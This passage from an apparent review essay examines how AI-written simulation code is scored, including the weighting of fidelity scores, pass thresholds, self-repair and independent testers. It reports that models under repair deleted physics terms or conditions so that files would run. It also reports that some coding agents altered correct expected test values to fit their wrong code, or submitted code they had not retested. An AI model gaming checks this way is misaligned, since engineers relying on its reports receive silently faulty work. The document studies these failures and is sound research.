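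*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that every weighted average has this problem. Suppose system A gets full marks on everything except one critical item of weight w, where it gets zero, so its score is 1 − w. System B gets the same mark b on every item, with b above zero but below 1 − w. A ranks higher, although it fails the critical item completely and B does not. The paper concludes that a score may rank systems that already meet the essential requirements, but should not determine whether they meet them.

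The minimum and the geometric mean penalize a single failed component more than the ordinary mean does. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example with four components, three at 0.9 and one at zero. The ordinary mean is about 0.68, while the minimum is zero and the geometric mean is close to zero. Neither would easily replace the IFS formula. Each checkpoint is either met or failed, so a geometric mean of the checkpoints would be zero after any failure, and the score would again be pass or fail. A geometric mean of the five subscores (terms, coefficients, boundary conditions, initial conditions and time scheme) would give the faulty rod 0.87, slightly higher than its present score, because it would have 0.5 for boundary conditions and 1 for the rest.

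Strict pass-or-fail scoring treats harmless and ruinous faults alike. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (2026) describes a one-line bug that made the top boundary insulating instead of grounded but changed the result by only 0.2%.

### How a large problem dilutes a fault

The IFS is a share of the total weight, so the same fault lowers the score less in a problem with more checkpoints. If the total weight is at least w/0.15, a file whose only fault has weight w still scores 0.85 or above, and counts as a good execution if it runs.

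| Only fault in the file | Weight | Total weight at which the file still reaches 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing time derivative | 4.0 | 26.7 |
| Wrong main operator | 3.0 | 20 |
| Wrong type of boundary condition | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Right operator with a wrong value | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Missing source | 0.7 | 4.7 |

Steady diffusion through a membrane has one diffusion term and two boundary conditions, worth about 7 points in total. A boundary condition of the wrong type lowers the score to 0.71, so the program counts as a false execution. The same mistake in the rod problem, which has 14 points, lowers the score only to 0.86, and the program counts as a good execution.

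For the reaction chain from A to B to C, the three time derivatives, three diffusion terms and six boundary conditions are worth 33 points in total, before any other checkpoints are counted. A file with two boundary conditions of the wrong type would lose at most 12% of the points, so it would pass. A file missing only the time derivative for one substance would also pass, although that fault has the largest weight. These figures follow from the published weights and assume that no other checkpoint fails.

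Dilution makes 0.85 a stricter standard for a membrane than for a reactor. It doesn't necessarily make difficult problems look easy, because they also leave more room for mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored only 0.73 on the reaction chain.

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) limits dilution in a benchmark of factual answers by sorting the checks into three tiers of importance, worth 60%, 30% and 10% of the score however many checks each contains. Minor checks then cannot outweigh the critical ones, but critical checks still dilute one another. If the reaction chain's ten terms and six boundary conditions shared the top tier equally, each would be worth less than 4% of the score.

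A more direct remedy is to make some requirements compulsory. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, failing a "blocker" caps the score, for example at 0.60, and failing a "gate" reduces it to zero. If using the right type of boundary condition were a blocker with a cap of 0.60, the faulty rod would score 0.60 and the reaction chain with one wrong boundary would score at most 0.60. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that blockers lowered the score of 7.8% of runs and gates reduced 2.3% to zero. Claude Opus 5.5 lost the most, 3.7 points, but the models' ranking did not change.

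Graders still have to decide whether a simulation meets each requirement, which is harder when the graders are models. *MechFoundry* (2026), a study of AI-generated engineering simulations, grades geometry, boundary conditions and materials separately, and any failed criterion makes the grade "low". A panel of Claude Fable 5.1 sessions and a panel of GPT-6 Astra sessions graded the same simulations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.19 to 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A strict rule may make such disagreements worse, because a different judgment on one criterion can change the grade from "high" to "low". The IFS avoids disagreement between graders because ordinary code applies its checks.

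### Other thresholds

Song and colleagues report good executions only at a threshold of 0.85. Their correction procedure also stops once a file scores 0.85 or higher against the model's own contract, so it aims for the same value that the audit uses to define success. Its advantage over other kinds of repair might be smaller at a stricter threshold.

They did test a different threshold, the one that defines a "hard case", normally a task on which the directly written file scored below 0.7. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing from a contract and then correcting the file raised the average score on hard cases by 0.273 with the normal threshold, 0.341 with a threshold of 0.6 and 0.212 with 0.8. The procedure therefore helps under all three definitions, though part of the gain may come from selecting the worst first attempts, since a second attempt at those tasks would tend to score higher anyway.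 The test does not measure how many programs would count as good executions if that threshold were 0.80 or 0.95.

The published counts give a rough idea of what a threshold of 1 would do. Four models wrote 880 files directly, and 766 of these could be parsed but contained at least one fault, so at most 114 were perfect. Even if the three main models wrote all 114, that would be only 17% of their 660 files. After execution-only repair, which hardly changed the average scores, 35% to 43% of the files were good executions at a threshold of 0.85. A threshold of 1 would probably cut that share by more than half, although some of the excluded files would have only harmless faults.

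### What the weights decide

Suppose one rod file omits the time derivative, while another fixes the right end at 20 degrees and uses the wrong conductivity. With the published weights, they score 0.71 and 0.79. If all six checkpoints counted equally, they would score 0.83 and 0.67, and the order would reverse.

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) argue that a marking scheme supports a verdict only if every weighting it allows produces the same winner, and that an evaluator who needs a winner anyway should state the extra assumption used to pick one. They gave six models 1,345 comparisons between two answers, each better on some criterion, and told the models not to choose between them. Without a reasoning mode, the models still picked a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Whenever a model picked the same answer in both orders of presentation, that answer was the one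 that won on more criteria, as if the model had weighted all criteria equally.

In the main comparison by Song and colleagues, contract-guided writing and correction still scored higher than direct writing when terms, boundary conditions, initial conditions and the time scheme had equal weights. But for GPT-5.4, the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.005 to 0.037, barely excluding zero.

The equal-weight test also leaves out the coefficient subscore, which got worse. Its gains match the change in the plain average of the other four subscores. The last column of the table gives the average of all five, weighted equally.

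| Model | Published weights | Equal weights, without coefficients | Equal weights, with coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.072 | +0.058 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.046 | +0.021 | +0.011 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +0.183 | +0.107 | +0.055 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6's coefficient subscore fell from 0.74 to 0.49, and its overall gain disappears if coefficients count about 0.92 times as much as each of the other parts. For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, coefficients would have to count nearly three times as much to erase the gain. By the standard of Pan and colleagues, the improvement is fairly well supported for those two models, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it depends on treating coefficients as less important than the other parts. If the checking program failed to find many of the correct coefficients, Sonnet's gain is more secure than the last column suggests.

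The subscores also help locate the loss. Sonnet's coefficient subscore had already fallen to 0.435 when the model wrote files from a contract, before any correction. The corrections then raised the subscore slightly, so the cause is more likely to be how the model writes from a contract or how the program reads those files.

An average over tasks can also hide a loss. Sonnet's mean score rose from 0.744 to 0.816, but its scores fell from 0.911 to 0.871 on steady heat conduction and from 0.834 to 0.826 on time-dependent heat conduction. Those two families contain 102 of the 220 tasks. About 84% of the net gain came from the 48 tasks on elastic and permanent deformation. On heat conduction alone, Sonnet's directly written files scored slightly better, although GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash improved on both heat families.

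### Terms that nobody requested

Suppose a model writes a rod file that is correct except for an unrequested heat source of 100 W/m³. The right end settles at 78 degrees instead of 68. The published IFS formula covers only requested items, so the file still scores 1.

The software that Song and colleagues used probably penalises extra terms, since one of their proofs assumes it and their error counts include one category that combines missing and extra terms. But they don't publish a weight for an extra term, and their theorem that every departure lowers the score covers only requested items. If the deduction for an extra source were 0.7 points, the same as for a missing one, the rod would score 0.95 and still pass.

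Anyone could settle this by adding a source to a correct file and scoring the file with the released code. Either way, a source from a kernel outside the mapping table should not lower the score, because the program leaves such kernels out.

### Reporting a score and choosing its weights

A report of a graded score should give the subscores, overall and for each family of tasks, and the results for several thresholds, including 1. It should also state the share of terms that the checker could not map. Song and colleagues report a share of 0.5% for the experts' files, but it could be higher in files written by models.

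Song and colleagues score unparsable files as zero. This makes sense for a user who needs a working file, but it can reverse a comparison. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Flash's files averaged 0.765 when it wrote its own contracts and 0.772 when GPT-5.4 wrote them. The 0.765 includes 12 failures scored as zero. Without them the average would be 0.81, though those tasks may have been unusually hard. A report should therefore give the number of failures and the average with and without them.

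Researchers could calibrate the weights against measured error by planting one fault at a time in correct files from every family, running each file and recording the error in the quantity the user asked for. The same fault can cause different errors in different problems. Holding the rod's end at 20 degrees, for instance, ruins the answer with air cooling but hardly changes it with fast-flowing water. If errors vary as much within one type of fault as between types, the weights would have to depend on the problem.

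Expert rankings could capture harm that a single run does not show, such as a fault that matters only when someone reuses the file. Experts would compare pairs of faulty files without seeing the scores, and researchers would keep only the sets of weights that reproduce most of the experts' choices. If the experts largely agreed and all the remaining sets favoured the same model or method, its lead would no longer depend on one team's choice of weights.

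## Whether a model can find the errors in its own code

The easiest way to deal with a faulty program is to ask the model that wrote it to check and correct it. Whether this works depends largely on what information the model gets. In execution-only repair, the model gets at most a report of how the program failed to run. After such repair, about 40% of all files in the MooseBench audit were still false executions.

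### Repair by deletion

Suppose a rod file contains the correct cooling condition, but the condition refers to a heat-transfer coefficient that the file never defines. MOOSE stops with an error. The model can remove the error by defining the coefficient or by deleting the condition. But if it deletes the condition, MOOSE treats the right end as insulated, and the rod warms to 100 degrees instead of 68.

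Song and colleagues write that when part of a file refers to something undefined, the model typically deletes that part. In one MooseBench task, on the deformation of an elastic solid, the first file contained the right stress terms but never defined the material's stiffness. When given its own code and a general request to review it and fix any problems, the model removed the stress terms. The new file could be parsed but contained no physics, and its fidelity score fell from 0.61 to 0.00.

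In another task, the first file scored 0.90 and had only a small mismatch in a material property. The model rewrote the whole file to fix it but lost two of the three boundary conditions and changed the time scheme, and the score fell to 0.41.

These are chosen examples, and the averages suggest that such large losses are not typical. Across all 220 tasks, execution-only repair left the three main models' mean scores almost unchanged or slightly higher. The clearest decline was on elastic problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean fell from 0.69 to 0.60, while the means for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash hardly changed.

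*Reliability by Architecture* describes the same problem in an unrelated system. An input file for a simulation of underground rock produced warnings about its scheduled events. A model regenerated the file, and the warnings disappeared, but the new file lacked the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited before taking a time step. The system now lets the model propose only a local edit to an existing file. Ordinary code applies the edit to a copy, checks that the required parts are still there, and keeps the original if any are missing.

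Song and colleagues also tested a model under explicit pressure to produce code that runs. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash 20 tasks that combine several kinds of physics and told it to write a minimal substitute if the full simulation was too difficult.

| Method | Files that ran, of 20 | Mean fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 4 | 0.711 |
| Written to run | 16 | 0.722 |
| Written from a contract and corrected | 17 | 0.829 |

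Four of the files written to run scored at least 0.1 lower than the direct versions, although the average rose slightly. One was the carburising problem from the previous section, which the model reduced to the temperature along a line. Everything it removed, such as the equation for carbon, could have caused an error. The instructions allowed such substitutes, so the test doesn't show how often models simplify a problem without permission. But in the last row, the model got about as many files to run while keeping the physics.

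Repair can also work very well. *A four-level executable validation protocol for evaluating LLM-generated topology specifications* (2026) tests models on simulations of heating and ventilation systems. In its November 2026 results, 67.1% of Claude Opus 5.5's first attempts reached the highest of four levels, a stricter standard than convergence, and 97.1% did after one repair. Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 64.3% to 80.0%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 5.7 points over three repairs. Some answers had been cut off at the output limit, so part of the gain may come from finishing them.

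### Feedback about the equations

Song and colleagues use a correction procedure that shows the model what is wrong with the physics. The model writes a contract and then a file based on it, and a checking program scores the file against the contract. If the score is below 0.85, the model receives a list of the differences and an instruction to change nothing else. The model gets up to two rounds of correction, and the program discards any revision that lowers the score.

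In the earlier example of two quantities in a tube, the list included the missing link and the wrong condition at one end. One round of corrections raised the score from 0.62 to 0.98.

The table gives the mean scores over all 220 tasks in May 2026.

| Model | Written directly | Written from a contract | With corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.800 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.756 | 0.769 | 0.802 |
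| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.599 | 0.668 | 0.782 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, most of the gain came from writing the contract, before any feedback. For the other two models, the corrections contributed more. Nearly all the gain from repeated rounds seems to come from the first. In a separate run with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the mean rose from 0.715 to 0.782 after one round and to 0.786 after two.

The procedure also reduced false executions. The next table compares it with execution-only repair; the same program filled mechanical gaps in both cases.

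| Model | False executions, execution-only repair | False executions, contract and corrections | False share of those that ran, contract and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 31.4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 39.1% | 27.7% | 32% |

The improvement is larger than it appears in the first two columns, because more files also ran. Good executions rose from 35–43% of all files to 57–60%. About a third of the programs that ran were still wrong by the study's definition, so an engineer could not accept one without further checks.

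The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Execution-only repair started from files that the models had written directly, while the other procedure started from files written from a contract. Giving both procedures the same first drafts would show how much the list of differences contributes.

On the hard cases, where the direct file scored below 0.7, scores rose by 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.22 for GPT-5.4 and 0.41 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Part of this gain is regression to the mean, because a low first score tends to be followed by a higher one. The published averages imply that scores on the remaining tasks, which started higher, fell by about 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04. Some of that decline is the same effect in reverse, and some may be real harm. Researchers could measure regression to the mean by having each model write every file directly a second time and recording how much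 the hard cases improve.

### When the contract is wrong

In ordinary use, the contract is the model's own interpretation of the request, and if that interpretation is wrong, corrections can introduce errors. Suppose the contract fixes the right end of the rod at 20 degrees, but the model's code has the correct cooling condition there. The program reports a boundary condition of the wrong type, and the model replaces the correct condition with the wrong one. The rule that discards worse revisions doesn't prevent this, because the revision scores higher against the faulty contract.

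Song and colleagues found that files were closer to the experts' contracts when the model's own contract was accurate. The table gives the final files' mean scores from their test in which models used each other's contracts.

| Contract written by | Code by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Code by GPT-5.4 | Code by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.765 | 0.783 | 0.791 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.772 | 0.792 | not tested |
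| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.784 | not tested | 0.796 |

The differences are small. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 scored 0.782 and 0.802 with their own contracts, so repeating the experiment changed the results about as much as changing the contract's author did.

A contract from another model helped less than would be expected if models often misread a request and repeated the misreading in the code. But the test is weak evidence about vaguer requests, because MooseBench's complete descriptions leave little room for misreading, and two models may misread a request in the same way.

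### Solving a task once and solving it every time

Many agents now check their own work by writing and running tests. In November 2026, Hamdi and colleagues studied how well this works on 17 harder tasks that extend FEM-Bench. The tasks include metals that deform permanently, bending plates, cracks that open along an interface, and vibrating structures. Some tasks have several versions that give the model different numbers of ready-made helper functions.

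As in the first FEM-Bench study, the model writes a Python function that must match a reference on preset inputs. The description gives the formulas and often the solver settings, so the benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a specified calculation and provides little evidence of whether the model can work out what an engineer wants.

Fifteen models each made five attempts at every task without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its attempts correct, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%. DeepSeek V4 Flash came last at 32.9%. Fourteen of the models wrote one of the mesh generators correctly every time, but only 4 of 75 attempts succeeded at the shape functions of the Specht triangle, formulas that describe how a small piece of a plate bends.

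Hamdi and colleagues report two measures of repeated success. Pass@3, the earlier pass@k with k = 3, is the chance that at least one of three attempts is correct. Pass^3 is the chance that all three are. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate of Pass^3 for a task is

Pass^3 = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3)

Suppose three of five attempts at a task succeed. Only two failed, so any three attempts chosen from the five include at least one success, and Pass@3 is 100%. Only one of the ten possible choices consists entirely of successes, so Pass^3 is 10%. Estimates for a single task are rough. If the model's true success rate were 60%, the two chances would be about 94% and 22%. The averages over 17 tasks are more reliable.

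Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise code. The simpler setup, SimpleAgent, lets a model run Python and submit its function once the latest run has ended without an error. The other, OpenHands, is a general coding framework with a file editor and internet access.

| Model and setup | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no code execution | 90.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, SimpleAgent | 96.5% | 77.1% |
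| Claude Opus 5, OpenHands | 91.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no code execution | 70.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SimpleAgent | 80.6% | 38.2% |

With SimpleAgent, Claude Opus 5 almost always solved a task at least once in three attempts, but it succeeded in all three only about three quarters of the time. The second figure matters more to an engineer who relies on the agent repeatedly without checking its work. Running code made GPT-5.6 Luna more likely to solve a task at least once, but did not make it more consistent.

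DeepSeek V4 Flash gained the most, doubling its share of correct attempts from 32.9% to 65.9% with SimpleAgent. Running code can evidently help a lot, but across the 102 combinations of model and task, SimpleAgent increased the number of successes in 41 and reduced it in 12.

### Why agents accept wrong code

The agents submitted 926 functions, and 249 of them (27%) were wrong. The agents had done some checking before submitting each of the 249. Hamdi and colleagues had three language models classify what went wrong with the checking, and a fourth decided the 145 cases where the first three disagreed. A submission can fall into several categories.

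| Failure | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks are too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took symmetry and similar properties as proof that its formulas were right |
| Tests share the code's error | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter in both the function and the expected results |
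| Agent adjusts the test to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with its own wrong value |
| Agent changes the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula and submitted it without running it again |
| Tests are too lenient | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

The two largest figures are less informative than they look. The judging models saw the reference code and the benchmark's test results. Once they knew which input had exposed the error, they could easily conclude that the agent should have tested it. The study also did not classify the checks agents ran before correct submissions, and many of those agents may have tested just as little.

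The 28.5% matters more for self-checking. An agent that has tested too little can write more tests, but if it has misunderstood a parameter, more tests based on the same misunderstanding will also pass. The cases where an agent adjusted its tests resemble Claude's defence of its wrong graphene results, since in both the model explained away correct evidence.

The failure to retest is simpler to fix. Fourteen of the 15 cases occurred in SimpleAgent, which requires the last run to succeed but doesn't check that the agent submits the code it ran. A few lines of ordinary code could add that check.

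### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between two agents. The coder writes the function. The tester receives the same task description and a compiled version of the function, which it can run but not read. It writes tests, reports discrepancies to the coder and keeps its tests for the next version. Only the tester can submit the result.

In one task on a rubber-like material, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a function that reproduced a known exact solution almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra, as the tester, tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. A first correction reduced the failures to 4. Astra then moved the whole edge of the material by the same distance, which should move every interior point by that distance too, but one point moved by the wrong amount. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the corrected function passed all 27 tests Astra had written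 by then, as well as the benchmark's own.

| Coder | Tester | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None, no code execution | 93.5% | 68.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | 97.6% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | None, no code execution | 93.5% | 79.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.8% | 84.7% |

The pair with Astra as coder achieved the best results in the study. With Fable as coder, the pair got 75 of 85 attempts right, compared with 74 when Fable worked alone. The study didn't test either model alone as an agent that could run code, so the pairs' gains could come from running code, from the extra computation or from the second agent. Hamdi and colleagues recommend comparing one agent with two agents under the same budget.

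The two pairs submitted 16 wrong functions in total, and the tester approved all of them. Fifteen were on two tasks that require the model to write the Specht shape functions itself, which most models could not do. A second model evidently helps little when neither model knows the formula.

The model that scored higher at writing tests was not the better tester. On the study's separate test-writing tasks, graded as in the first FEM-Bench study, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with 82.6% of its tests and Claude Fable 5.1 with 49.9%, yet the pair with Fable as tester did better. Both models scored 100% for their tests of the Specht shape functions, then approved wrong versions of those functions. Rejecting a fault planted by a researcher is apparently easier than finding one made by a model.

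### How independent a checker must be

A checker can be made independent by limiting what it sees or by using a different model. The evidence for the first is fairly consistent. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs five models had written for general programming tasks. Tests the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently of it. Asking the models to reason step by step made no difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes the likely cause: a model that sees faulty code often takes the faulty behaviour as intended and writes a test that confirms it.

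The evidence on using a different model is mixed. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small web services and tests for them, then measured how many of 46 planted faults various sets of tests detected.

| Who wrote the tests | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| The model that wrote the code, in the same conversation | 85.1% |
| The same model, in a fresh conversation | 95.4% |
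| GPT-5.5, in a fresh conversation | 85.1% |

One planted fault stopped a service from recognising a repeated request from the same user after the user had logged in again. The original code handled this case correctly, but the model that wrote it never tested this behaviour. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the description, wrote tests that often caught the fault.

A different model brought no advantage here, although GPT-5.5 used about half as many tokens and may have been weaker at the task. The experiment shows that a fresh conversation helps against incomplete tests. But the original programs were all correct, so the experiment could not show whether the same model would repeat a misunderstanding.

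Studies of models' real mistakes suggest that a model might be worse at catching its own errors than another model's. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models judged answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. The study measured how much accuracy rose when only the accepted answers were counted. If 60% of all answers are right and 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged those of a different model family. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose answers were more similar to their own.

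*Verification Mirage* (2026) reports a similar bias on questions about medical images. All six models tested were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a fresh conversation that did not reveal the answer's source. The odds of accepting it were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each model was overall. Neither study involved code, where a checker can run the program instead of only reading it.

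These results are compatible. A fresh conversation may be enough to find what the first attempt left untested, while finding a shared misconception may require a different model, an expert or an outside reference. A different model may also miss the error. Sion and April cite a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had developed independently still tended to fail in the same places.

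A checker can also reject correct code. In the same study, tests written by a fresh copy of the model would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, even after the researchers allowed for a defect in their test software. Some of those tests required behaviour that the description did not specify.

To find out how independent a checker must be, researchers would need programs with errors that models made, alongside correct programs for the same tasks. The 249 wrong submissions would be a good start, but the set should also include simulations written from ordinary, incomplete descriptions, where misreadings are more likely. Some checkers would see the coder's whole conversation, some only the code and some only the description. Each group would include the model that wrote the code, an equally capable model from another developer and a human expert, and all the models would get the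 same amount of computing. Researchers would count the errors each checker caught and the correct programs it rejected, counting misreadings of the description separately from other errors.

The most useful figure for misreadings would be how often the coder and the checker make the same one. Suppose each misreads a certain kind of description 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will misread it only 1% of the time. When the checker is a fresh copy of the coder's model, a measured rate close to 1% means the copy is independent enough, but a rate close to 10% means it catches almost none of the misreadings, and the engineer needs a checker that reads the description differently.
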